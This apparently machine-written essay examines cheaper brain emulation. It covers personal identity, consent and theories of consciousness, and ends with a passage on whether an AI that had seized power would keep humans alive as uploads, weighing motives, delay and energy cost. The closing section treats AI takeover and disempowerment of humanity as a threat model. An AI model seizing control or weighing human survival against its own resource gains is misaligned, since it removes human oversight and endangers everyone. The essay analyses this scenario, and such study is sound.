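Some theories imply that no emulation of Maria is Maria, whatever it costs. Parfit's Physical Criterion requires enough of her brain to go on existing as the brain of a living person. A narrow version of the Psychological Criterion also rules out emulations, because it requires psychological connections to have their normal cause, which for memory includes the brain. Parfit prefers wider versions that accept other causes. He compares these causes to artificial eyes that give a blind person accurate visual experiences,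 which would be just as good as seeing even if someone refused to call it that.

Eric Olson, a philosopher at the University of Sheffield, argues in *Précis of The Human Animal* (2008) that people are biological organisms. Wherever there is a human person, there is a human animal with the same brain and surroundings, so it should have the same thoughts. If Maria were something other than this animal, two thinkers would be sitting in her chair, and she could never know which of them she was. The simplest solution is that she is the animal. An organism lasts as long as its biological life continues, so on this view psychology has nothing to do with her identity. She was once an embryo with no memories, and she could survive in a permanent vegetative state.

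Moving Maria's cerebrum into another head would move her psychology without moving the animal. Uploading would move only information. Olson argues in *The Central Dogma Of Transhumanism* that a material thing can't travel as information, any more than someone can send a shoe by telegraph. It can replace all its matter gradually, but not all at once. A perfect emulation of Maria therefore fails criterion 6c just as a crude one does, and paying for more detail would make no difference to whether she survives.

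Defenders of uploading often reply that a person is a pattern, which can exist in a computer as well as in a brain. Olson objects that a body contains many patterns, and nobody can say which one does the thinking. He also argues that a pattern cannot change, while people do. The first objection is a particular problem for simplified emulation. The detailed and pruned Marias share their large-scale patterns but not their small ones, so the pattern theory can't settle whether they are the same person until someone decides how much detail belongs to the pattern that is Maria.

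Olson's theory leaves open whether an emulation would survive being replaced with a cheaper model. An operator would usually simplify an emulation that was already running, not a living brain. Olson warns against assuming that all possible people persist under the same conditions, and gives intelligent computers as an example. Even if the emulated Maria isn't the human Maria, she could be a new person who might or might not survive the replacement. Parfit's questions about degree would then apply to her.

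Testing the pruned copy against the detailed emulation causes a further problem, because the operator has to run both, and both are psychologically continuous with the earlier Maria. They are two people, so they can't both be identical with her. The Psychological Criterion avoids this contradiction by requiring that only one person be continuous with her at a time, so during the test neither copy is Maria. Olson finds such a rule arbitrary, since a second copy on another machine has no effect on the first. Parfit concludes instead that identity isn't what matters, and that having a replica is about as good as ordinary survival. An operator who rejects Parfit's conclusion may have to choose between checking a copy's fidelity and preserving the person's identity.

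### Replacing a brain in small steps

In *Mind Uploading*, Chalmers (2014) is unsure whether an upload is the same person as the original, because he finds the arguments on each side closely matched. If a scan leaves a man named Dave unharmed and produces a digital copy, the natural view is that the biological Dave keeps his possessions and his friends, and that the copy is someone else. It is then hard to see why destroying the biological Dave would turn the copy into him.

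On the other side, suppose surgeons replace 1% of Dave's brain each month with circuits that do exactly the same job. Replacing one piece surely doesn't kill him, so he should still exist after a hundred months, when the whole brain is artificial. The same process could be sped up to take hours or seconds, and it isn't obvious why replacing everything at once would be different. Chalmers is fairly confident that people would survive gradual uploading, and leans towards survival in the instant case, but says he would hesitate before undergoing it.

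Professional philosophers are divided too. In a 2009 survey of 931 of them, which Chalmers reports, 34% favoured a psychological view of personal identity, 17% a biological view and 12% a further-fact view. When asked about a teletransporter that rebuilds a person from new matter, 38% leaned towards survival and 31% towards death.

The gradual argument assumes that each new part behaves exactly like the old one, so it does not carry over directly to cheaper emulation. If each of the hundred replacements kept 99% of the remaining psychological connections, each step would look harmless, but only about 37% (0.99¹⁰⁰) of the connections would be left at the end, which is below Parfit's threshold of half.

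Chalmers also discusses people who change their whole cognitive architecture after uploading. If the change happens one component at a time, with reasonable psychological continuity at each stage, he thinks it reasonable to say that the original person survives. By that standard, a person might survive even drastic simplification if the operator made it gradually. Slowness alone doesn't protect the person, because an operator that paused Maria between steps could spread the work over a century without giving her any time to adapt. Gradual change is better for her if she keeps running between steps, notices what she is losing and can ask the operator to stop.

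### Injury, drugs and ageing

Families and the law still treat someone as the same person after a stroke, decades of medication or the slow loss of memory in old age. If a stroke that destroys a piece of cortex doesn't end a person's existence, a simplification that changes an emulated person less than a stroke shouldn't either.

This is a strong argument about identity, because a theory that counted every small loss as death would imply that ordinary ageing kills people many times over. The noise-level standard is also stricter than survival requires, since people survive injuries and drugs that change them much more than the random variation in their synapses does.

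But someone who survives an injury as the same person can still be seriously harmed. Nobody would excuse a surgeon for removing healthy brain tissue to cut the hospital's electricity bill just because the patient was still the same person. The argument also applies least to the drifting copy, because it relies mostly on losses that families can see, while the drifting copy loses nothing visible and differs only in what it later becomes.

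A common reply is that natural change is gradual, so people have time to adjust, while an operator can simplify an emulation instantly. This distinguishes simplification from ageing but not from strokes, which are sudden. An operator could also meet the objection by simplifying the emulation gradually, as in Chalmers's example.

A better reply is that an optimizer, unlike an injury, will remove whatever its tests measure least. If it tests conversation and job performance, it may cut into grief or old friendships, because losing them doesn't lower the score. It would also apply the same simplification to everyone, whereas strokes damage different people in different ways, so others can remember or do what one patient can't. A rule that slightly weakened curiosity in every emulated person would leave nobody with the old level of curiosity to notice the change.

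Losses that an operator chooses could also be milder than natural ones. An operator that cared about Maria could keep every memory she valued and remove only what she no longer used. Much therefore depends on the operator's goals and on whether it stops making cuts. Injuries rarely recur at regular intervals, but an operator that accepts a 5% loss once could use the same argument to justify another after every round. Twenty rounds would leave 0.95²⁰, or 36%, of the original.

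### Consent to simplification

Whether altering or uploading a mind counts as death can depend on consent. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt estimates how many people would die if AI systems with goals their developers did not intend seized power. In a footnote, he counts a modification as death if it is made without informed consent and the person would either consider it about as bad as death or become an extremely different person. An example is an AI rewiring everybody's brain to approve of it. He also counts uploading someone who had not consented and would not accept it on reflection, but not uploading someone who consents.

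If the definition of death ignored consent, an AI could replace every human mind with a contented admirer and no one would count as having died. But the same edit produces the same person with or without consent, so it is unclear how consent can determine whether the original has died.

For Olson, consent can't preserve identity, because it doesn't keep an organism alive. On Parfit's account consent can matter, because an intention that someone later carries out is itself a psychological connection, and deliberately changing one's own character is a normal kind of change. A radical, unwanted change caused by tampering directly with the brain breaks continuity of character, at least on the narrow version of the Psychological Criterion. Consent can therefore make an edit part of Maria's own life, though it can't restore the memories and traits that the edit removes. Greenblatt's definition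 makes most sense as a way of counting the losses people would regard as fatal, not as a theory of identity.

By that definition, the pruned copy probably involves no death, unless Maria would have considered losing those memories as bad as dying. The drifting copy is harder to classify because the operator changed only her learning rules, and she did not become an extremely different person at any single moment. If she does become one after ten years, an operator who altered the rules without asking has slowly caused the kind of change the footnote describes.

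Informed consent requires Maria to know what she would lose, but the losses that matter most here are the ones tests don't detect. An honest operator could tell her which neurons and synapses it planned to simplify, what had happened to other people whose emulations were simplified, and how long those people had been observed.

Consent from the cheaper copy itself is worth much less. A copy might approve of its simplification because it no longer has the memories or values that would make it object. Parfit describes a similar problem in his 1973 essay. A young Russian socialist who expects to inherit large estates signs a document that will give the land to the peasants and can be revoked only with his wife's consent. He fears that his ideals will fade, so he asks her to promise to refuse if he ever wants to revoke it. When he later asks, she may feel that her promise was to the young man,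 and that his older self can't release her from it.

Maria could leave a similar instruction that no simplified version of her may authorise further simplification. The operator would then have to restore the detailed Maria from storage, show her how the copy had changed, and ask her to decide. In the case of the drifting copy, her decision would be much better evidence than the copy's own approval. Restoring her would also create a second Maria, whom the operator would then have to switch off or keep running.

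Poverty can also keep consent from being fully free, because almost anyone will agree to a cheaper model if the only alternative is deletion. Linssen and Koene expect companies to sell emulation at different levels of fidelity, and warn that people who can't afford the best may have to live with mental impairments. Low-fidelity models might even cause mental disorders that don't occur in nature. Linssen and Koene suggest legal minimums for fidelity, similar to human rights, and liability for operators whose cheap models damage the people who run on them. Such rules need a court or government that can enforce them against the operator.

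Storing the original state would make consent easier to give, because Maria could later recover what she had lost. At the earlier cloud price of $20 per terabyte a month, storing 5.4 petabytes would cost about $1.3 million a year. That is less than 0.2% of the $700 million it costs to run the detailed emulation in real time. But a distilled student running on a single H100 would cost about $17,500 a year, so the archive would cost over seventy times as much as the student. An operator trying to cut costs would save most by deleting the archive, and then nobody could restore Maria or find out what the cheaper version lacked.

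## Whether a cheaper emulation is still conscious

A copy could have all of Maria's memories and habits and still feel nothing. No agreed test can detect this, because a copy without experience could describe feelings as fluently as a conscious one. We can still ask under which theories of consciousness a cheaper emulation would be conscious, and how good the arguments for those theories are.

### Replacing neurons one at a time

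*Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (Chalmers, 1995) gives the best-known argument that a silicon brain would be conscious. Qualia are the felt qualities of experience, such as the look of red or the throb of a headache. Chalmers defends a principle of organizational invariance, which holds that any system with the same functional organization as a conscious system, at a fine enough grain, has experiences of exactly the same kind.

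To specify a system's functional organization, one lists its components, the possible states of each, and the rules by which the current states and inputs determine the next states and outputs. It doesn't matter what the components are made of. To have the same experiences, two systems with the same organization must also be in corresponding states, since a sleeping twin doesn't share the experiences of a waking one. Having the same functional organization is close to Sandberg and Bostrom's definition of emulation, but it also requires the two systems to divide into parts in the same way.

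The fading-qualia argument supports the principle by supposing it false:

1. Suppose a silicon system could have the same organization as a conscious man's brain and yet have no experience.
2. Surgeons replace his neurons with chips, one by one. Each chip responds to signals exactly as the neuron did, so his organization and behaviour never change.
3. He starts with vivid experiences and ends with none. They must either vanish suddenly or fade.
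4. If they vanished suddenly, swapping a single neuron could switch a whole field of experience on and off. No known fundamental law contains a jump like that.
5. If they fade, then somewhere in the middle is a man, whom Chalmers calls Joe, who sees a faint pink where he used to see bright red. Joe still judges that the red is vivid, because his organization hasn't changed.
6. Joe is therefore conscious, rational and attentive, but wrong about almost everything he experiences. Chalmers finds this so implausible that he concludes the experiences don't fade.

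The philosopher John Searle imagined a different outcome, in which the patient knows he is going blind and tries to cry out, but hears his own voice report a red object. Chalmers replies that a new belief would require some change in how the brain works, and by hypothesis there is none. Some blind patients with brain damage insist that they can see, but their reasoning is impaired, unlike Joe's.

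In a second version of the argument, a man has a silicon duplicate of one small brain circuit in his head, and a switch determines whether his brain uses the original or the duplicate. If silicon produced different colour experiences, flipping the switch back and forth would make an apple he was staring at look red, then blue, without his noticing. Chalmers adds that molecules in a living brain shift all the time without affecting what its circuits do. If experience depended on details like these, the colours people see might already be changing without anyone noticing. This is a good reason to think that errors smaller than the brain's own noise don't matter to consciousness.

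In *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, Mogensen points out that the principle is only a conditional, so it could be true even if the laws of nature allowed only neurons and their supporting cells to have the required organization. Mogensen resists the argument itself partly by appealing to vagueness. If it is vague whether Joe is having a given experience, there may be no definite fact for him to be wrong about.

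### How coarse the parts may become

Chalmers's chips are exact equivalents of the neurons they replace, but models that need less computation usually aren't. He says a system's organization must be described in enough detail to determine how the system would behave in any situation. He thinks a description at the level of individual neurons is probably detailed enough, and a coarser one might be. At the level of neurons, a simplified neuron that sends the same spikes satisfies the principle, even if it leaves out processes inside the cell. In practice, simplified neurons send slightly different spikes, so extending the principle to them requires assuming that a small change in organization makes only a small change in experience. This assumption fits Chalmers's remark that fundamental laws are continuous, but he doesn't argue for it separately.

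It also doesn't matter that a computer uses the same processor for many neurons. Chalmers imagines replacing each neuron with a tiny person who does its job. These people gradually take over one another's tasks, keeping written records, until one person does all the work. He thinks the experience would survive as long as the pattern of causes did, though the worker wouldn't be the one having it.

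Distilled regions are a harder case, because distillation replaces millions of neurons with a single component. Suppose an operator replaces Maria's visual cortex with a student network that sends exactly the same spikes to the rest of her brain. The rest of her brain would still make the same judgements about what she sees. If her visual experience had faded, she would be as badly mistaken as Joe, so most of the argument still applies.

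The argument relies on the premise that a rational, conscious person couldn't be so wrong. But if the operator also replaces the regions that form those judgements, a conscious person may no longer be there. Chalmers allows that a system with no experience might misjudge whether it has any, since no conscious person would be making the mistake. The argument therefore weakens as the replaced parts get larger, and it gives almost no support to the claim that a student replacing the whole brain at once is conscious.

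Chalmers's rule about behaviour doesn't settle how large the parts can be. One could describe a whole brain as a single component with an enormous number of states, and that description would determine the brain's behaviour. So would a table listing which state follows which. Chalmers clearly has smaller parts in mind, but gives no rule for how small they must be.

### A machine that looks up its answers

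In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, the philosopher Ned Block describes a machine that holds a sensible conversation without thinking. Its programmers list every possible hour-long typed conversation in which one side's replies make sense, perhaps by working out what an imaginary Aunt Bertha would say. Each time someone types a sentence, the machine finds the listed conversations that match the exchange so far, picks one, and types its next line. Block says the machine has "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers thought of every reply in advance.

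Block used the machine to attack the view that intelligence is just a capacity for sensible behaviour, and the example also counts against a purely behavioural test of consciousness. He compares the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by passing each one's moves to the other. The man plays brilliantly on both boards, but the games are no evidence that he understands chess.

*In support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015) argues that no machine that only memorised its answers could pass a behavioral test. Block supposes 10¹⁵ meaningful 20-word sentences and a hundred sentences an hour, which gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible hour-long conversations. Storing only one reply to each thing the questioner might type still leaves about 10⁷⁵⁰ branches. But Block argues that the machine only has to be logically possible to refute a definition of intelligence.

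Only physically possible systems matter to an operator. A student the size of Kimi K3 has about 10¹³ bits, so it can store almost none of the lookup table's branches and must work out its replies by some more general method. The table therefore shows that good behaviour doesn't guarantee a mind, but it doesn't show that any affordable student lacks one. Block thinks the table lacks a certain richness of processing, but admits to being unable to say exactly what that is.

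Block also doubts that a computer thinks when it calculates the changes in a description of someone's neurons. It might only be calculating what that person would think. If so, even the most detailed digital emulation would not think. Block only sketches an argument for this, and accepts that some symbol-manipulating machines could be intelligent. The test is whether the causal relations among a machine's states mirror those among a person's mental states. An emulation with a variable for every neuron has a much better chance of passing than a student model trained only on behaviour.

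### Olympia and idle machinery

Tim Maudlin (1989), in *Computation and Consciousness*, asks how little a machine can physically do while still running a program. He starts with Klara, a clockwork computer whose program supposedly produces a toothache. Klara's memory is a row of water troughs, each full or empty. He then builds a lazier machine called Olympia:

1. He notes which troughs Klara uses on one particular run and rearranges them in that order. If Klara uses a trough twice, a pipe connects two copies of it.
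2. An arm moves once along the row, filling and emptying troughs as Klara did. It takes no notice of what they contain, so on its own it computes nothing of interest.
3. A float in each trough is chained to a copy of Klara, jammed at the corresponding point in the run. If the water level ever differs from the original run, the float moves and releases that copy, which takes over.

Olympia would respond correctly to any input, so she is running Klara's program. But when she repeats the original run, the arm carries out every step and the copies of Klara stay still. If running the program is enough for a toothache, Olympia has one. The arm without the copies does not have a toothache, although the physical activity is the same in both cases.

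Maudlin then imagines hanging a second wedge between the gears of each jammed copy, without touching the gears. The copies could no longer take over, so Olympia would no longer be running the program. On the computational view, her toothache would stop because of pieces of metal that never affected anything. Maudlin concludes that consciousness can't depend on computational structure alone, because experience at a given moment should depend only on what is physically happening then.

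*Conscious Computations* replies that Maudlin confuses an algorithm for computing a function with the computations that actually take place. Another possible reply is to accept that what a machine would have done can matter to what it experiences. Maudlin still allows that a brain made of silicon or water pipes could be conscious, because real signals would pass between its parts.

Event-driven simulation seems unlikely to remove consciousness on either view. A synapse that no spike has reached resembles one of the jammed copies, because it does nothing now but would respond if a spike arrived. Skipping its updates loses nothing if only activity matters, and the event-driven version also keeps every unused capacity in case those matter. In a real brain, a resting synapse slowly recovers its resources, whereas the computer works out that recovery later in a single step. Maudlin's example casts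 doubt on the idea that the slow recovery contributes to experience. If two recordings showed every neuron firing in exactly the same pattern, researchers would infer the same experience, even if someone had cut an uninvolved synapse between the recordings.

The two views disagree about whether an emulation is conscious while stored results are replayed. Suppose an operator restarts Maria every morning from the same saved state, with identical inputs and random numbers for the first ten minutes. The operator could compute those minutes once and replay the recording on later days, with the full emulation ready to take over if anything changed. This arrangement is almost exactly the same as Olympia. If having the right capacities is enough, even when they go unused, Maria is conscious during the replay. If consciousness needs the activity itself, she is not conscious until the replay ends,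 although she later remembers those ten minutes as if she had experienced them.

Smaller stored results raise less doubt about consciousness. If a program uses a table to look up exponentials, or even one neuron's responses, the neurons still send one another signals. The more of the brain each stored answer covers, the closer the emulation comes to Block's machine. A whole brain almost never returns to exactly the same state, so large stored results would save much computation only for copies that restart from the same state, together or repeatedly.

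### Networks with and without feedback

Some theories tie consciousness to the way a system's parts affect one another. Recurrent processing theory requires feedback from later stages of processing to earlier ones. Integrated information theory (IIT) uses a quantity called φ to measure how much a system's parts affect one another as a whole. Under IIT, a feedforward network, in which signals never return to an earlier stage, has a φ of zero and therefore no experience.

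Doerig, Schurger and colleagues (2019), in *The Unfolding Argument*, object that a feedforward network can do whatever a recurrent one does. Suppose a recurrent network updates its state x from its previous state and an input I:

xₜ = f(xₜ₋₁, Iₜ)

After three steps the state is

x₃ = f(f(f(x₀, I₁), I₂), I₃)

One can build each f as a separate layer, so that signals only move forward and the final output stays the same. More generally, a large enough feedforward network can approximate any relation between inputs and outputs as closely as one likes.

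Experiments on consciousness rely on people's reports, or on measurements that reliably correlate with those reports. The recurrent network and its feedforward twin would give the same reports in every experiment. If those reports are good evidence of consciousness, the twin is a counterexample to the theory. If a theorist insists that the twin is unconscious despite its reports, no experiment could support the claim. Doerig and colleagues conclude that theories of this kind are either false or outside science.

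Defenders of IIT accept that such twins exist and hold that the feedforward one is unconscious. They start from features they think every experience must have, such as being unified, and derive what a physical system needs to have them. *Why does time feel the way it does?* (2024) applies this method to the experience of time. It takes a grid of units connected in one direction and works out what each group of units, in its present state, specifies about causes and effects. According to IIT, these causes and effects and the overlaps between them account for everything in the experience.

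In *First-person experience cannot rescue causal structure theories from the unfolding argument*, Herzog, Schurger and Doerig (2022) reply that this undermines itself. If experience can differ while every report stays the same, experience doesn't influence reports, so nobody should trust the reports on which IIT bases its starting points.

A critic can also reject the assumption about evidence. Once researchers have learned which brain activity accompanies experience in people, they might reasonably use that activity to judge a system whose reports are in doubt. The argument would also count against many theories besides those it was aimed at. For example, global workspace theory holds that information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many processes at once, but a lookup table could give the same reports without a workspace.

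A distilled, feedforward student could behave exactly like Maria, but IIT would imply that it wasn't conscious. Doerig and colleagues would say that no experiment could support that conclusion. Their argument shows only that behaviour can't distinguish the student from a network with feedback, not that the student is conscious.

An operator has a reason to keep the feedback, because a network that carries its memory forward can be far smaller than a feedforward one, as the trained copies of single neurons showed. A feedforward copy of a whole person would need that person's entire past as input at every moment. A small student network would almost certainly store some of its own state instead, so the simple case of φ = 0 is unlikely.

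### Theories that exclude ordinary computers

Under IIT, feedback in the program wouldn't make an emulation conscious anyway. The theory's defenders calculate φ for the physical parts of the computer, and a chip has the same transistors and wires whatever program it runs. They conclude that an ordinary digital computer would have almost no consciousness even if it simulated a human brain perfectly. On this view, paying for a more detailed model wouldn't make the emulation more conscious. That would take different hardware, perhaps a neuromorphic chip whose physical connections copied the brain's.

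Searle rejected digital minds for another reason. In his best-known example, a man who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following written rules for handling the symbols. The man still doesn't understand Chinese, so Searle concluded that running a program isn't enough for understanding. He also thought the mind was as likely to depend on its biochemistry as "lactation, photosynthesis, or any other biological phenomenon". Maudlin, who agrees with the conclusion, thinks the Chinese example fails to prove it. If a man worked through a program for toothache by hand, nobody would expect his tooth to hurt. Any pain would belong to a separate mind, and the same could be true of any understanding of Chinese.

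The neuroscientist Anil Seth is a prominent recent defender of biological naturalism, the view that consciousness depends on the biology of living things. Klatzmann and Doerig (2026) reply in *What biology can, and cannot, tell us about conscious AI* by separating two versions of the view.

In one version of this view, a machine could process information exactly as a brain does, but only the brain would be conscious. Klatzmann and Doerig argue that no experiment could support this. They describe a blind patient who reported seeing simple shapes or flashes when implanted electrodes stimulated the visual part of the brain. If biology matters apart from anything it does, one could always doubt that such a patient saw anything, however consistent the reports were. Still, they concede that the view could be true, so the lack of a test should not reassure someone deciding whether to become an emulation.

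In the other version, biology matters because it can do something that computers can't. One proposed example is the continuous voltages of neurons. A computer has to round them, so its simulation of a chaotic brain drifts away from the original. Klatzmann and Doerig answer that weather simulations drift too, yet still reproduce how hurricanes form and move. A defender of this version would have to show that consciousness depends on something the simulation misses.

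This debate matters for cheap emulation even if a computer can copy everything that biology does. Klatzmann and Doerig note that experiments have linked consciousness to dendritic integration, the way a neuron combines inputs along its branches. Nobody has shown that a computer can't reproduce this process, but point-neuron models leave it out. Other researchers have proposed a role for astroglia, a type of non-neuronal brain cell that the baseline emulation also omits. Simplifying an emulation could therefore remove something consciousness depends on before anyone has identified it.

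### What each view implies for each saving

*From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026) sorts theories of consciousness by the level of description they treat as critical: behaviour, computation, a system's own causal structure, the living organism, or the organism together with its environment. The table applies a similar sorting to cheaper emulations. Each entry shows whether the emulation would be conscious if the view in that row were true.

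| What consciousness needs | Event-driven running | Reduced neurons | Distilled regions | Student trained on behaviour alone | Lookup table |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The right behaviour | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The organization of the neurons (Chalmers) | Yes | Yes, if the spikes match | Likely for one region, unclear for all | No guarantee | No guarantee |
| A coarser process, such as a global workspace | Yes | Yes, if the process survives | Yes, if the process survives | Only if training recreates it | No |
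| A biological process that computers can copy, such as dendritic integration | Yes, if the model includes it | No, if the simplification removes it | Doubtful | Doubtful | No |
| The right physical causal structure (IIT) | Not on ordinary chips | Not on ordinary chips | Not on ordinary chips | Not on ordinary chips | Not on ordinary chips |
| Living matter (Searle, biological naturalism) | No | No | No | No | No |

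An event-driven emulation is at least as likely to be conscious as a brute-force one, while a student trained on behaviour is sure to be conscious only if behaviour is enough. Anyone unsure which view is right can weight them, as Chandaria and colleagues do in a statistical model. Suppose someone gives 10% to the view that behaviour is enough, 60% to the view that the organization of neurons is both necessary and sufficient, and 30% to views that exclude ordinary computers. An event-driven emulation then has a 70% chance of being conscious, the same as brute force. A student that shares none of the neurons' organization has a 10% chance.

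These figures depend heavily on the starting weights. When Chandaria and colleagues applied their model to current language models, the results ranged from below 1% to about 80%, depending on the assumptions. They warn that this range shows only how sensitive the answer is to those assumptions. But views that no digital mind can be conscious lower all the figures equally, so they give an operator no reason to prefer an expensive emulation to a cheap one.

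### Less computing and less experience

A cheaper emulation might also have the same kind of experience, but less of it. *Quantity of experience* (Bostrom, 2006) begins with two brains in identical states. Bostrom calls the view that they have two experiences Duplication, and the view that they share one Unification. Under Unification, copying a brain in agony would add no pain, and in an infinite universe, where every possible brain state probably exists somewhere already, nobody could ever cause any pain. Bostrom thinks this is reason enough to accept Duplication.

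A 2008 mailing-list post, *Re: Bostrom Paper*, calls that step wishful thinking. The complaint is partly fair, since wanting our actions to matter doesn't show that they do. The post suggests that ethics could survive because some histories are rarer than others. Bostrom also makes an argument about evidence. In an infinite universe, some observers will misread any measurement. We can discount their readings only because accurate ones are far more common, but under Unification each possible experience would occur just once.

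Bostrom imagines splitting a conscious computer lengthwise to find out when one mind becomes two. He first draws an imaginary plane through every wire and component, then slides in a layer of insulation, and finally moves the halves apart. Drawing the plane changes nothing, and the halves are already independent before they are moved apart. The second mind must therefore appear with the insulation, which lets each half respond to different inputs on its own. Bostrom concludes that what a system would do in other circumstances helps determine how many minds it has, which Maudlin finds hard to accept.

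Before the insulation goes in, the computer contains enough copper to run two minds but has only one experience. So the amount of material or current doesn't determine the amount of experience. The same reasoning suggests that an event-driven emulation has just as much experience as a brute-force one, although it does far less arithmetic.

Bostrom considers a computer whose logic gates give the right output only 99% of the time, and supposes that on one run they all happen to be right. He then considers a series of such machines, from perfectly reliable gates to completely random ones, that all happen to go through the same steps. The first machine is conscious and the last is not running a program at all, but Bostrom thinks a sudden cut-off between them would be arbitrary. He concludes that the quantity of experience falls smoothly along the series, so that a machine might have 0.85 of a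 mind, although the experience would feel no different.

If Bostrom is right, Joe's experience could fade without Joe being wrong about it. Red would look as bright to him as ever, but there would be less of the experience, just as there is less when one person sees red than when two do. This weakens the fading-qualia argument, though Bostrom adds that Chalmers's principle might still be true for other reasons.

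This worry probably has little effect on real savings. At 99% reliability, the chance that a million gate operations are all correct is about 1 in 10⁴³⁶⁵, so a machine that runs an emulation successfully must be far more reliable than that. Random numbers that imitate unreliable synapses don't count as faults, because the computer is following its program when it uses them. The worry would apply mainly to chips that saved energy by tolerating frequent errors.

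Many people will find it hard to understand how 0.3 of a pain could hurt exactly as much as a whole one. Bostrom mentions the alternative that in such cases it is indeterminate whether the computation takes place. The Global Priorities Institute's *Mind and Value Research Agenda* leaves open whether consciousness comes in degrees and whether pains of the same intensity could differ in their degree of consciousness. It also asks whether the length of an experience should be measured by the clock or by how long it seems to the subject. Measured by the clock, an emulation running at a thousandth of human speed would suffer a thousand times longer from the same headache. Chalmers's argument doesn't strictly rule out that speed affects the experience itself, but he sees no reason to expect that it does.

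A cheaper emulation can also lose both an ability and the experience that goes with it. Chalmers observes that dogs have a poorer experience of colour than people and are correspondingly worse at telling colours apart. If a simplified visual system merges shades that Maria could once distinguish, her experience of colour has probably become poorer too, and an ordinary colour test would reveal it.

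Duplication matters most to an operator that wants many copies of the same person. It could compute a thousand identical Marias once and send the result to a thousand virtual bodies. If Duplication is true, this produces one experience instead of a thousand, and the operator would have to repeat the computation to produce the other 999. If Unification is true, repeating it would add no further experience. Once the copies see or hear different things, their experiences are separate under both views, and the operator has to compute each copy anyway.

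## Whether an AI in control would run the cheaper version

A cheap emulation of someone will exist only if whoever controls the computers wants to run it. An AI that had taken power would not need people for work, because other AI could do the same work for much less. Hopes that it would keep them anyway usually rest on how little this would cost. The argument runs:

1. The AI has at least a slight reason to keep people.
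2. It acts on slight reasons only when the cost is tiny.
3. Better scheduling, simpler neurons and distillation lower the cost of running people as software.
4. These methods therefore make it more likely that people survive as software.

The third premise is true of the running cost, but the conclusion also requires running costs to be a large part of what it takes to keep people. For an AI with the resources of whole galaxies, they are a negligible part.

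### How slight a reason is enough

In the 2025 Redwood Research notes, Ryan Greenblatt gives two reasons why an AI might keep people alive: it might care about them a little, or someone else might offer it something in return. He puts the chance of at least a small motive at about 85%, and the chance that a small motive both exists and is enough at about 70%. In the comments he is somewhat less optimistic. He gives 35% to AIs caring enough to spend more than a ten-billionth of their resources on keeping people alive, and 75% to trade providing a reason to spend that much, if the AIs care about such trade and nobody offers more for a different outcome. One commenter puts the chance of even a little caring, from any source, at no more than 10 to 15%. All these figures are guesses, and Greenblatt calls the notes low-effort.

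An AI in control would need a motive to run emulated minds, even if doing so took very few resources. Yudkowsky, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, imagines an AI that surrounds the Sun with solar collectors. If it left a gap so that sunlight still reached Earth, it would lose about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of its energy. Asking it to do so is like asking Bernard Arnault for $77 of his $170 billion, which he could easily afford but has no reason to hand over. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* is more hopeful that an AI would have the motive, but agrees that it is essential. Once an AI has a strong enough advantage over humanity, it can let humanity survive using almost none of its resources, but this helps only if it is unwilling to allow extinction when avoiding it takes so little.

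Another commenter uses an example about fruit to show that the second premise is ambiguous. If peaches and apples cost the same, someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at five cents buys only peaches, rather than spending 1% of the fruit budget on apples. An AI might likewise prefer a world with people in it but always have a better use for the resources they would take up. Greenblatt replies that by slight caring he means a willingness to give up a billionth or a trillionth of one's resources, whatever else that share could be used for. People seem to care about some things in this way, since few would kill aliens to get their planet. The commenter doubts that reinforcement learning would produce this kind of caring in AIs.

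A lower price could matter a great deal to an AI that chooses like the fruit buyer, for whom apples become the better buy once they cost less than a hundredth as much as peaches. Whether cheaper emulation could change the AI's choice in this way depends on how much of the total price it can reduce.

### Most of the cost is delay

Greenblatt estimates that preserving Earth would reduce an AI's long-run resources by less than a billionth. Keeping living people in shelters while industry wrecked the planet would reduce them by less, and keeping people only as uploads might reduce them by about a trillionth. Most of this loss comes from delay. The expansion of the universe keeps carrying galaxies out of reach, so an AI that starts spreading later gets fewer of them. *but why would the ai kill us* points out that even the energy from burning the biosphere could speed up an AI slightly and let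 it reach more galaxies.

Matolcsi (2024), in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, cites a calculation by the philosopher Toby Ord that a year's delay loses about three galaxies, or one part in five billion of the reachable universe. For a delay of d years,

share lost = d / (5 × 10⁹)

A billionth therefore equals a delay of five years, and a trillionth equals about 44 hours. At Greenblatt's figure for uploads, collecting and scanning everyone on Earth would have to cause less than two days of delay.

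Running the emulations would take far less energy than this, even on the AI chips of the 2020s. The table uses 700 watts per H100 chip and the chip counts estimated earlier. The figure for bodies is Yudkowsky's and covers only the energy people's bodies use, not the energy lost in growing food.

| How eight billion people live | Power per person | Total power | Share of the Sun's output |
|---|---|---|---|
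| Living bodies | 100 watts | 8 × 10¹¹ watts | 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| Distilled students, one chip each | 700 watts | 6 × 10¹² watts | 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| Event-driven emulation, 40,000 chips each | 28 megawatts | 2 × 10¹⁷ watts | 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Brute-force emulation, a million chips each | 700 megawatts | 6 × 10¹⁸ watts | 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ |

Ord's figures imply about 15 billion reachable galaxies. If each has a hundred billion stars, brute-force emulation of everyone alive would take about 10⁻²⁹ of the energy from all those stars. Greenblatt allows a trillionth for uploads, which is a hundred quadrillion times more.

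### Uploads or living bodies

If delay is the main drawback, uploading may not save much compared with keeping people physically alive. Greenblatt thinks keeping people physically alive would cost at most about a thousand times as much as uploading them. One commenter, who was comparing generations of living people with scans that an AI stores and perhaps never runs, was surprised that the ratio was so low.

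Greenblatt answered that the AI would have to collect people before its industry kills them whether it then shelters them or scans them, and the two delays seem comparable. After that, even giving humanity a whole star would use far less than 10⁻²⁰ of the total. The commenter asked whether sparing people would force the AI to start its industry on the Moon or Mercury, which would be slower. Greenblatt suggested that it could build at full speed on Earth until it had the capacity to make shelters, pause while it moved people into them, and then continue. He expects this to take less than a year and probably less than a month. The commenter partly accepted the point, but added that a tiny share of the universe still contains many galaxies.

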